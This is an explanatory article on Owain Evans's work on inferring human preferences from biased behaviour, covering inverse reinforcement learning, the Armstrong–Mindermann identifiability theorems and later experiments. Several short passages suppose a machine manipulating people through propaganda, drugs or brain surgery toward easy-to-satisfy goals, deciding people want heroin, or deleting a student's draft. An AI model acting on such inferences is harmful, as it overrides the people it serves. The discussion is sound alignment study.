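# Owain Evans's early work on value learning and the debate over inferring preferences from irrational people

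## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why Evans said biases must be modelled

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. Economists do something similar when they estimate what people want from what they buy, and some AI researchers hope that machines could learn human values in the same way. This is difficult because people often act against their own preferences when they lack information, plan badly or give in to temptation.

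Owain Evans is an AI alignment researcher who now directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, according to 80,000 Hours. He worked on this difficulty at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from about 2015 to 2018. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans argued with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford University that a machine that infers people's preferences from their choices needs an explicit model of their ignorance and bias.

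### From actions back to rewards

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem starts with a set of states, which are the possible situations of the agent and its surroundings, and a set of actions. For a car, the states might be its possible positions and headings, and the actions might be steering and braking. A transition function gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward, whereas IRL takes a record of actions and infers the reward function behind them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour, and Evans objected to the assumption that the behaviour is optimal.

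Learning preferences from behaviour is attractive for AI safety because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that machines should learn the goal from people instead. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he imagined a domestic robot that watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should work out that people value coffee in the morning. Books, films and the web also hold a vast record of what people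 do and what others think of it. Russell later made the idea a principle of his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020): "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

In the slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues explained why they would infer people's preferences rather than ask people what they want or copy what they do. People act on preferences that they cannot report in numbers, such as those behind their driving or a detailed holiday plan. Copying has a different problem, because they saw the reward function as the enduring cause of behaviour and the policy as its contingent effect. A 1930s driver's exact movements are of little use to a self-driving car, but the driver's wish to arrive quickly and safely still applies. Ng and Russell had already made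 the same point, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

Any record of behaviour fits many reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in Bayesian form in 2007. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the inferring, starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R. It then works out how probable the observed actions would be if R were the true one, and multiplies the two:

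P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the learner rescales the products so that they add up to one. Everything turns on the middle term, which requires a theory of how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual theory is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often and err only at random. In symbols, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

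P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

where EU is expected utility, the reward from the action itself plus the average reward that the agent expects to follow. The number α sets how noisy the agent is. At α = 0 it picks at random, and as α grows it comes ever closer to picking the best option every time. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

An example shows why this assumption is convenient. Suppose a person values either coffee at 3 and tea at 1, or the reverse, and the learner starts with even odds and α = 1. A coffee lover then picks coffee with probability 0.88, so after seeing one choice of coffee, the learner is 0.88 confident that the person prefers it. If the person has coffee on two mornings and tea on a third, the tea cancels out one of the coffees and the learner's confidence is again 0.88. Over a few months, a coffee lover's occasional choices of tea have little effect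 on the learner's conclusion. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still describe IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human, and they note that developers have used an approach similar in spirit to make large language models follow instructions.

### Errors that all point the same way

Evans objected that many human errors do not cancel out. Systematic biases repeatedly push choices away from the optimum in a predictable direction, so a learner that models all errors as random will misinterpret them as preferences. Evans and colleagues gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Such a learner counts each cigarette as further evidence that the person values smoking, so more data strengthens this mistaken inference.

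Good predictions won't reveal the mistake either. A learner that thinks the smoker loves cigarettes will still correctly predict that the smoker will have one tomorrow. In an essay on such failures, Evans and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boredom is right about 99% of the days. A learner that understands the goal could do better, but a few small errors about the plan would bring its accuracy below 99%. The essay classes these cases as model mis-specification, which means that the true process that produced the data is not among those the learner considers.

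Ignorance is the simpler source of error. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks from home to a café that has already closed. As an illustration, if she values a drink at 5 and the walk at −1, and is 90% sure that the café is open, then going has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, so she goes. A learner that assumes she knew the café was closed would naturally infer that she likes walking, and would miss her real preference for a drink there. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

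The other error that Evans and his colleagues modelled in detail was time inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and later abandons it although nothing has changed except the date. They modelled this as hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1+kd), where the constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the preference reverses, because $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23. The person now plans to wait for the larger sum, but will drop the plan once the $100 is less than nine days away.

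A k of 1 is steep, but any k above 0.1 produces a reversal with these sums. Exponential discounting, the traditional assumption in economics, never does so, because it shrinks value by the same proportion for every day of delay, which leaves the ratio between the values of the two payments unchanged. According to *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a CESifo working paper, a large literature finds that people discount financial rewards hyperbolically, although some researchers doubt that choices about money measure attitudes to time at all.

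Procrastination follows from the same formula. Suppose writing a tedious paper has a utility of −1 and brings a reward of 2.5 the day after, again with k = 1. Today, the person values writing it immediately at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and writing it tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. The person therefore waits, makes the same comparison the next day, and keeps waiting until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a case of this kind with nine days to the deadline. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the person caring little about the task, since an optimal agent would do it on the first day or never. When the person finished on the last day, that learner attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned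 a high probability to the person not caring.

### The agent model

Evans had built models of both kinds of error in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, his 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT. The 2016 paper combines them in one agent and starts from the noisy choice rule above. To add discounting, the authors attach a delay d to every calculation, counting how far ahead of the present the agent is looking:

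EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward function, which Evans's papers call the utility function. The first term is the utility of the action itself, discounted for its delay, d. The second is the utility the agent expects from the next state, s′, and the action it expects to take there, a′, with the delay one step longer. When the agent actually acts, d is zero.

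The formula does not specify how the agent predicts a′. Naive and sophisticated agents have the same utilities and the same k, but they predict a′ differently. A naive agent does not foresee that its preferences will change. It predicts a′ with the delay still running, at d + 1, as if its future self would weigh the options as it does today. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how its future self will actually choose.

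The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution p(s) over possible states of the world, such as "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed". The agent updates this distribution by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and averages expected utility over the states it still considers possible, so it can plan sensibly even when its beliefs are false.

The learner then has five unknowns to infer together: the utilities U, the beliefs p(s), the discount constant k, the noise level α, and a type Y that fixes whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Evans and colleagues collect these into one bundle θ and apply Bayes' rule to whole agents instead of to rewards alone:

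P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

They gave each unknown an independent uniform prior over a bounded range, discretized the continuous ones, and had the computer enumerate the combinations. They wrote the agent as a short program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models. Adding another bias means editing the agent's code, and WebPPL handles the inference. This works in a small grid of streets, and they listed more realistic settings as future work.

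### The donut shop and the café

Their main test case is a walk to lunch. Each restaurant has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed one a step later, which lets the model represent temptation. The following numbers are illustrative and are not the paper's. A donut gives 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, for a total of 2. The vegetarian café gives 1 and then 6, for a total of 7. The donut shop stands three steps from the start, on the direct road to the café, which is five steps away. With k = 1, the donut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 from the start and the café 1/6 + 6/7 = 1.02. As the walker advances, the values change:

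| Steps to donut shop | Steps to café | Value of donut | Value of café | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.02 | café |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | café |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.45 | donut |
| 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.83 | donut |

A naive agent sets out for the café in good faith, changes its mind one step short of the donut shop, and goes in.

Suppose a learner that assumes noisy rationality, with α = 1 and no discounting, watches the last move. It compares a café lover (café 7, donut 2) with a donut lover who has those values reversed. The café lover would enter the donut shop with probability about 0.007, and the donut lover with probability 0.993. If the learner starts from even odds, it ends up 99% sure that the walker prefers donuts. Each repeat of the walk multiplies the odds by another 148.

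Suppose the learner also allows for a café lover who is naive and has k = 1. Such a person, comparing 4.00 with 1.83 at the door, goes in with a probability of 0.90. If the learner initially gives this explanation and the donut lover equal probability, it ends up giving the donut lover 53%. It is no longer confident in the wrong explanation, but it needs other evidence from the walk to identify the right one.

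In the paper's version, the route provides that evidence. The donut chain has two branches, and the walker heads towards the café before turning into the branch further from the start. An optimal agent who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and one who preferred the café would have gone on to the café. Under the paper's model, the walker is therefore either very noisy or naive. A naive walker must value the café more than the donut to have headed that way, but not by enough to resist the donut when passing the shop.

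A sophisticated agent predicts at the start that it will give in at the donut shop's door. It therefore values the direct road at 0.70, the value of a donut from where it stands. If a seven-step route to the café avoids the shop, that route is worth 1/8 + 6/9 = 0.79, and the agent takes it. It would accept eight steps but not nine. A learner that doesn't model temptation would attribute the detour to a fondness for walking or to noise.

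The detour could also come from ignorance. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer road is closed and the walker may not know it. The walker might have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The model allows for this by inferring the walker's beliefs and preferences together. If the walker firmly believed the shop was open, the path is most plausible for someone who likes noodles a good deal. Otherwise, the path gives no evidence about whether the walker likes noodles.

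The paper contrasts its method most sharply with the standard one in an example where an agent takes three walks, eating donuts on two and taking the long way round to the café on the other. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of only 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, though this rises if the prior makes heavy noise less likely. The answer therefore depends heavily on the learner's assumptions. Evans and colleagues checked such conclusions against the judgments of human subjects.

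They did not claim that ignorance and hyperbolic discounting were the whole of human error. A companion workshop paper, summarised in Kumar's Future of Life Institute account of the project, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), added agents with greedy or short-sighted planning. It found that the mistakes of a learner that assumes optimality "can get arbitrarily bad". Outside the group, *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models people as having two decision systems, and finds that IRL built for rational agents can misread their goals and recommend interventions that leave them worse off. In both studies, however, the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as the error. Evans described a harder case to Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, in which someone promises to clean the house but cannot resist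 a last-minute invitation to a party. An observer has to decide whether that was a bias or a taste for living in the moment.

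## Theoretical results on whether behaviour can reveal preferences

In their 2017 essay on model mis-specification, Steinhardt and Evans explained why more data only partly helps to determine whether an action was a mistake or reflected a preference.

More data could help explain the behaviour of the person who spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100. If a short-cut to the goal appears, a model in which she enjoys dull tasks predicts that she will ignore it, so the model is wrong if she takes it. Such observations are hard to get in practice. Online services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and even their longer records have gaps. A student's browsing history may show months of reading course notes but not the exam or internship she was preparing for.

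Their other example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies the health risks or assumes that he would relapse. Bob may smoke only because he is addicted, yet the theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans concluded that standard IRL would not find a person's true values even with data from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios. People judge cases like Bob's using their experience of addiction and their insight into others, which are hard to state as formal assumptions.

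Evans had thus already stated much of the later objection to his own approach. The essay describes Bob's case as a "more profound" kind of mis-specification, the problem of a learner that lacks the right explanation. The case is also one of non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit all possible data equally well, so the learner may have the right one and still be unable to single it out. One proposal that Steinhardt and Evans mention is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, though they thought it would be challenging to turn this into a workable and safe algorithm.

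The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had isolated the same difficulty in 2015. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open, because a more accurate model of behaviour only produces a better imitation. To make better decisions than people do, a machine must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this just by predicting behaviour more accurately. He accepted that a simple model of error is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but not for designing a city or running a company.

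### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. For simplicity, they assume the person always does the same thing in the same situation. They also give the learner the full policy π, so observing the person further would add no information.

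Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Such a planner is implausible as psychology, but nothing the person does could contradict it.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate. Consider a smoker who lights a cigarette after breakfast and never smokes in front of his daughter. All of these pairs predict his behaviour perfectly:

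| Planner | Reward for what he does | Reward for anything else | What he wants, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | anything but what he does |
| Indifferent: ignores reward | 0 | 0 | nothing |

A machine that modelled him with the greedy planner would bring him a cigarette at breakfast. If it used the anti-greedy planner, it would hide his breakfast cigarette and offer him one in front of his daughter. If it used the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do anything.

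Reversing both the planner and the reward function turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. This works for any pair, including a sensible one. Suppose the smoker wants to quit, and he resists smoking in front of his daughter but gives in to craving at breakfast. The reversed account is that he wants to smoke, and he succeeds at breakfast but fails in front of his daughter.

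Choosing wrongly can lose a lot of reward. Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Everitt and colleagues had shown that a machine with no information about how its reward signal is corrupted cannot be guaranteed a regret below half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted this theorem to show the same for a machine with no information about the planner.

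The half comes from comparing a reward function R with its reverse, −R. Suppose R is the function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and the best earns 10 and the worst −10. If the machine's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. Under −R, the same policy earns −4 and the best one earns 10, so the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 whatever the machine does, so one of them must be at least 10, half the gap. The person's behaviour fits both R and −R, so the machine cannot exclude either. This worst-case bound does not imply that a typical guess would do so badly.

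### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists also face rival theories that fit all the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists reject the angels because they add nothing, but a physicist who believed in them would still make correct predictions. With preferences, the choice matters in practice, because explanations that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to act very differently. One commenter on the post imagined a machine that decides people really want heroin, because they would seek it after trying it, and that avoiding it now is a mistake.

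Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. If a pair fits a person, running its planner on its reward function produces the person's whole policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. For example, the program for the indifferent planner stores the policy and outputs it for every reward function.

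A learner that favours simpler explanations typically halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in the program that encodes it. If the sensible account of the smoker takes 20 bits more than a degenerate one, it starts out about a million times less probable. The two accounts predict the same actions, so no observation will change that ratio.

The paper proves part of this argument and conjectures the rest. It proves that the degenerate pairs are within a constant c of the minimum complexity, and that reversing both planner and reward changes a pair's complexity by at most c. Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as negating a planner add no more than c to a program's length. They fail in some contrived languages, such as one in which the sensible account of a person is written as a single 0. Such a language is of little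 use, because its designer would already need to know the sensible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum complexity. They argue that it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the sensible pair depends on who is judging, it contains information that the person's policy does not.

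These arguments are plausible but informal, and the case against simplicity does not depend entirely on them. If the conjecture were false, the sensible pair would be among the simplest, but so would its reversal and the degenerate pairs. A preference for simplicity would then fail to identify the right pair, rather than favour a wrong one.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, published the reviews. One reviewer objected that the submitted draft simply assumed the sensible pair to be complex, and noted that the constant c could be large, in which case a vast number of pairs would count as close to the simplest. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the regret theorem. The final paper presents the complexity claim as a conjecture, but it still gives no figure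 for c, only the condition that it be intuitively low.

Another reviewer pointed out that existing IRL methods perform well enough without a guarantee of finding the true reward function. That is a fair defence of using IRL to copy an expert, but it does not answer Christiano's problem, in which the machine has to improve on the person.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest can still meet the requirement.

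### The assumptions in Evans's model

Evans's 2016 model avoids these results because it allows only a few kinds of planner, and in all of them the agent is more likely to choose options it expects to be better. The noisy choice rule multiplies each option's expected utility by α, so reversing the sign of α and of every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A learner that allowed negative values of α could therefore never tell a person's preferences from their opposites, but noisy rationality rules those values out. Similarly, the lunch examples exclude the greedy pair by assigning utilities to restaurants rather than to each step of a walk.

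These restrictions are normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a person's preference or as a mistake. They are reasonable, since most people would accept that nobody systematically pursues the opposite of what they want, but Evans could not have learned them from observing behaviour. The theorem therefore does not refute his method, but it does show that the preferences the method infers depend on these assumptions as well as on behaviour.

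Anyone who wants to extend the model faces a tradeoff. A narrow set of planners may omit the true one, and the learner may then become confident in a false conclusion. Adding planners reduces that risk but also adds ways to explain the same behaviour. If every planner is allowed, the learner can conclude nothing about what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair". They hoped that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. They also pointed out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and the research task is to identify them.

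Rohin Shah, who wrote introductory notes to the essays in the Alignment Forum's value learning series, drew a similar lesson from Christiano's problem. A machine needs to know how people are biased in order to outperform them, and Shah thought this was very hard to learn even from infinite data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, however, concern a learner that infers the planner and reward function together from a single stream of behaviour. A learner with another source of information about the planner is in a better position, and Shah and his colleagues later tested that possibility.

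The choice of assumptions matters even more when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that changes someone's behaviour through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. The new behaviour could mean that the person is still rational and, in the new circumstances, wants what they now pursue. It could also mean that their preferences are unchanged and the machine has overridden their planning. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the first explanation, it may gain by pushing people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

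### What a learner can recover when it knows the planner

Later theorists asked how much a learner could infer if it were given the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters that Evans had modelled. They found that observing such a person in one environment generally leaves the reward function too uncertain to determine what the person would do with consistent preferences, even if the learner knows the discount function and noise level exactly.

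Their gym example shows how this can happen. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit that follows, and 0 for going home at any point. With k = 1, a naive person at home values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and buys the membership. At the gym, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

A different reward function, which is not in the paper, produces the same behaviour. Suppose someone likes owning a membership (1), dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no later benefit from it (0). Like the first person, this one values buying at 1 and exercising at −1. If α = 1, both people buy a membership with probability 0.73 and exercise with probability 0.27. A learner that watches them in this setting can never tell them apart, even though exercising would leave only the first person better off.

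This ambiguity is less severe than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because observing the person in other situations can reduce it. If the gym closed down but went on selling memberships, only the person who likes owning one would be inclined to buy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, under a standard model of noisy choice, observing behaviour in several environments narrows down the reward function. Further observation cannot reduce the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because they assume that the person's behaviour in every situation is already known.

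Knowing the planner exactly is unrealistic, so *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asked how accurate the assumed planner must be. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that the noisy rationality model tolerates some kinds of error but not others. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. On Skalse and Abate's scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, the error can be at least 0.5, which they describe as very large.

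A roughly correct model of human bias does not guarantee roughly correct preferences, because large rewards can cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a learner assumes that a person values a reward one step away at 0.98 of its full size, when the true figure is 0.99. The learner could add a cost of 980 now and a gain of 1,000 one step later to the reward function without changing its predictions, since the two cancel out at 0.98. At 0.99 they leave a gain of 10, which would outweigh a real preference worth 1. This is a worst case, and a learner with good prior knowledge might never consider such a strange reward function.

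In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. They first assumed only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. A learner can then identify the best option well enough by taking whatever the person chose last. But no learner can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person values each option, because someone who settles on a favourite no longer reveals how much better it is than the rest.

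The result changes if the person gradually becomes noisily rational and the learner knows the noise level. If someone picks coffee over tea 88% of the time and α = 1, coffee must be worth 2 more than tea. A person's errors can therefore reveal how strong their preferences are, if the learner knows what process generates the errors.

Economists have separately reached a similar position. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the economic models that estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, and in both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A review of travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), warns that if a model leaves out something relevant, the inferred rewards may include the effects of people's beliefs or the constraints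 they face.

Despite these results, IRL has worked in narrow domains, as Christiano expected. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL. Such a system can recommend good routes without determining whether drivers avoid a road because they dislike it or wrongly believe it is slow.

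## Experiments with human judges and simulated agents

Researchers testing a method of inferring preferences need a right answer to compare its results with, but they don't have one for real people. Evans and his colleagues first compared their model with the opinions of human judges. Later researchers mostly used simulated people whose reward functions they had written themselves.

### Do people reason as the model does?

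Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In 2016 they showed subjects maps of two walks to lunch. One map showed a naive agent ending up in the donut shop, and the other showed a sophisticated agent taking a detour to the café.

The first experiment had 120 subjects, who had already seen the agent walk efficiently to the café twice and knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. They scored four explanations of the new walk from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation for the detour, ahead of alternatives such as a wish for variety. The researchers took the explanations from what people had written in a pilot study, so they did not introduce the idea of temptation themselves. But the set-up favoured this idea, because the earlier walks had shown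 that the agent liked the café and its accurate information ruled out ignorance.

The second experiment removed both of these clues. In their own words, 31 subjects explained the naive walk and 40 the detour, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". False belief and plain preference were both more common than temptation. One subject thought the walker "did not know there was a closer location" of the donut chain. Temptation also scored lower in the model, because even a naive agent takes that route only if its utilities for the café and the donut fall within a narrow range. The model's three leading explanations matched the subjects', though this is not a demanding test with only four categories, one of them "other".

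In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the same three walks as the model, two of them to the donut shop, and were asked which place the agent preferred. The model had inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the subjects chose the café. Evans and colleagues reported a margin of 7 points either way, so their interval, 47% to 61%, includes an even split. The true margin is probably wider, because 7 points is about one standard error for 50 either-or answers. A 95% interval would be about 14 points either way.

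The two figures also measure different things. If every subject had been 59% confident in the café and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The result counts against the idea that people simply assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts. But subjects would also have split about evenly if they could not tell and guessed.

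Even perfect agreement between the model and the human judges would not have shown that the model was accurate, because the walker was a figure on a map and had no real preferences to infer. Evans and colleagues wrote that finding a better standard than human judgment was a priority for further work.

Steinhardt and Evans published a simulation of procrastination in 2017 that did not rely on human judges. Of its two learners, only the one that assumed noisy rationality became confident that the procrastinator did not care about the task, and Steinhardt and Evans noted that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two. But they had scripted the delay and built the bias that explains it into the other learner's model, so the simulation shows the harm of leaving out the right explanation but does not show how a learner would find it.

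### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

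They therefore tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. Value iteration, a standard way to find the best policy in a small grid world, repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours until the effect of a distant reward has spread across the grid. A value iteration network performs similar updates in its layers, but with adjustable weights, so it can be trained to reproduce a person's planning errors. When the rewards are known, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the person's behaviour, and when the weights are known, it adjusts the rewards in the same way.

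Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both from behaviour with no further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which still does not distinguish someone who maximises a reward function from someone who minimises its reverse. They then tried two additional assumptions separately:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and then uses it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
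- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal plans. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations whose rewards are all unknown.

The demonstrations came from simulated agents on random 14×14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One agent was optimal. The others were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and two that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. All six also had noisy versions, for twelve in all. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to assume optimality or noisy rationality. They scored each learner by computing the best plan for its inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

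The last column below gives the published averages. The other two average the published scores for the agents without and with noise.

| Learner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network assuming noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
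| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Without the near-optimal start, joint training recovered almost nothing, as expected from the theorem. Yet this learner was the best at predicting what the agents would do after the walls moved. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% but still earned 98.1% of the possible reward when learning from that agent. Accuracy is a rough measure because several actions are often equally good, but the contrast strongly supports Evans's warning that good predictions do not guarantee correct preferences.

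### Was the gain "dwarfed"?

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped, but that this benefit was "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. That word is too strong for their figures. Learning the planner gained 7 to 10 points on average over assuming noisy rationality, while the loss was about 10 to 11 points. They measured the loss on the optimal agent, where the exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network with known rewards and 88.5% with the near-optimal start. Their text gives 86.2% instead of 88.5%, but in their full results that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards alternately.

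Across all twelve agents, the exact planner did worse than either learning method, mainly because of noise. It earned only 8.7% from the agent whose only flaw was random error. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality, but the paper reports no such test. Shah later told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that someone willing to assume noisy rationality would not need the network and so would do better than the comparison suggests.

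The agents without noise are a bigger problem for Evans's argument. The exact planner treated all five biased ones as optimal and still earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, more than either learned planner earned on any of them. Ignoring a systematic bias therefore did little harm in these grids. This is partly because the score, as Shah told Filan, depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and an agent that reaches the best square by a poor route still reveals where that square is. Evans's donut eater, by contrast, never reaches the café, and random grids may contain few such traps.

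The results for hyperbolic discounters with added noise are the study's strongest support for Evans's position. Assuming noisy rationality earned 77.3% with the naive discounter and 74.5% with the sophisticated one, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 98.5% and 98.8%. The planner with the near-optimal start earned only 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming noisy rationality. The large gain therefore required thousands of examples in which the learner was given the agent's rewards.

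Shah had expected known rewards to help far more than they did on average. By the 2020 interview, he mostly accepted noisy rationality as a reasonable model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still thought it would probably lead to the wrong reward function when people's mistakes were systematic. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He thought a system asked to design a city would read books, survey residents and check its plans with the user, and that watching people perform the task would make up much less than a fifth of its work.

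### Fitting the noise level

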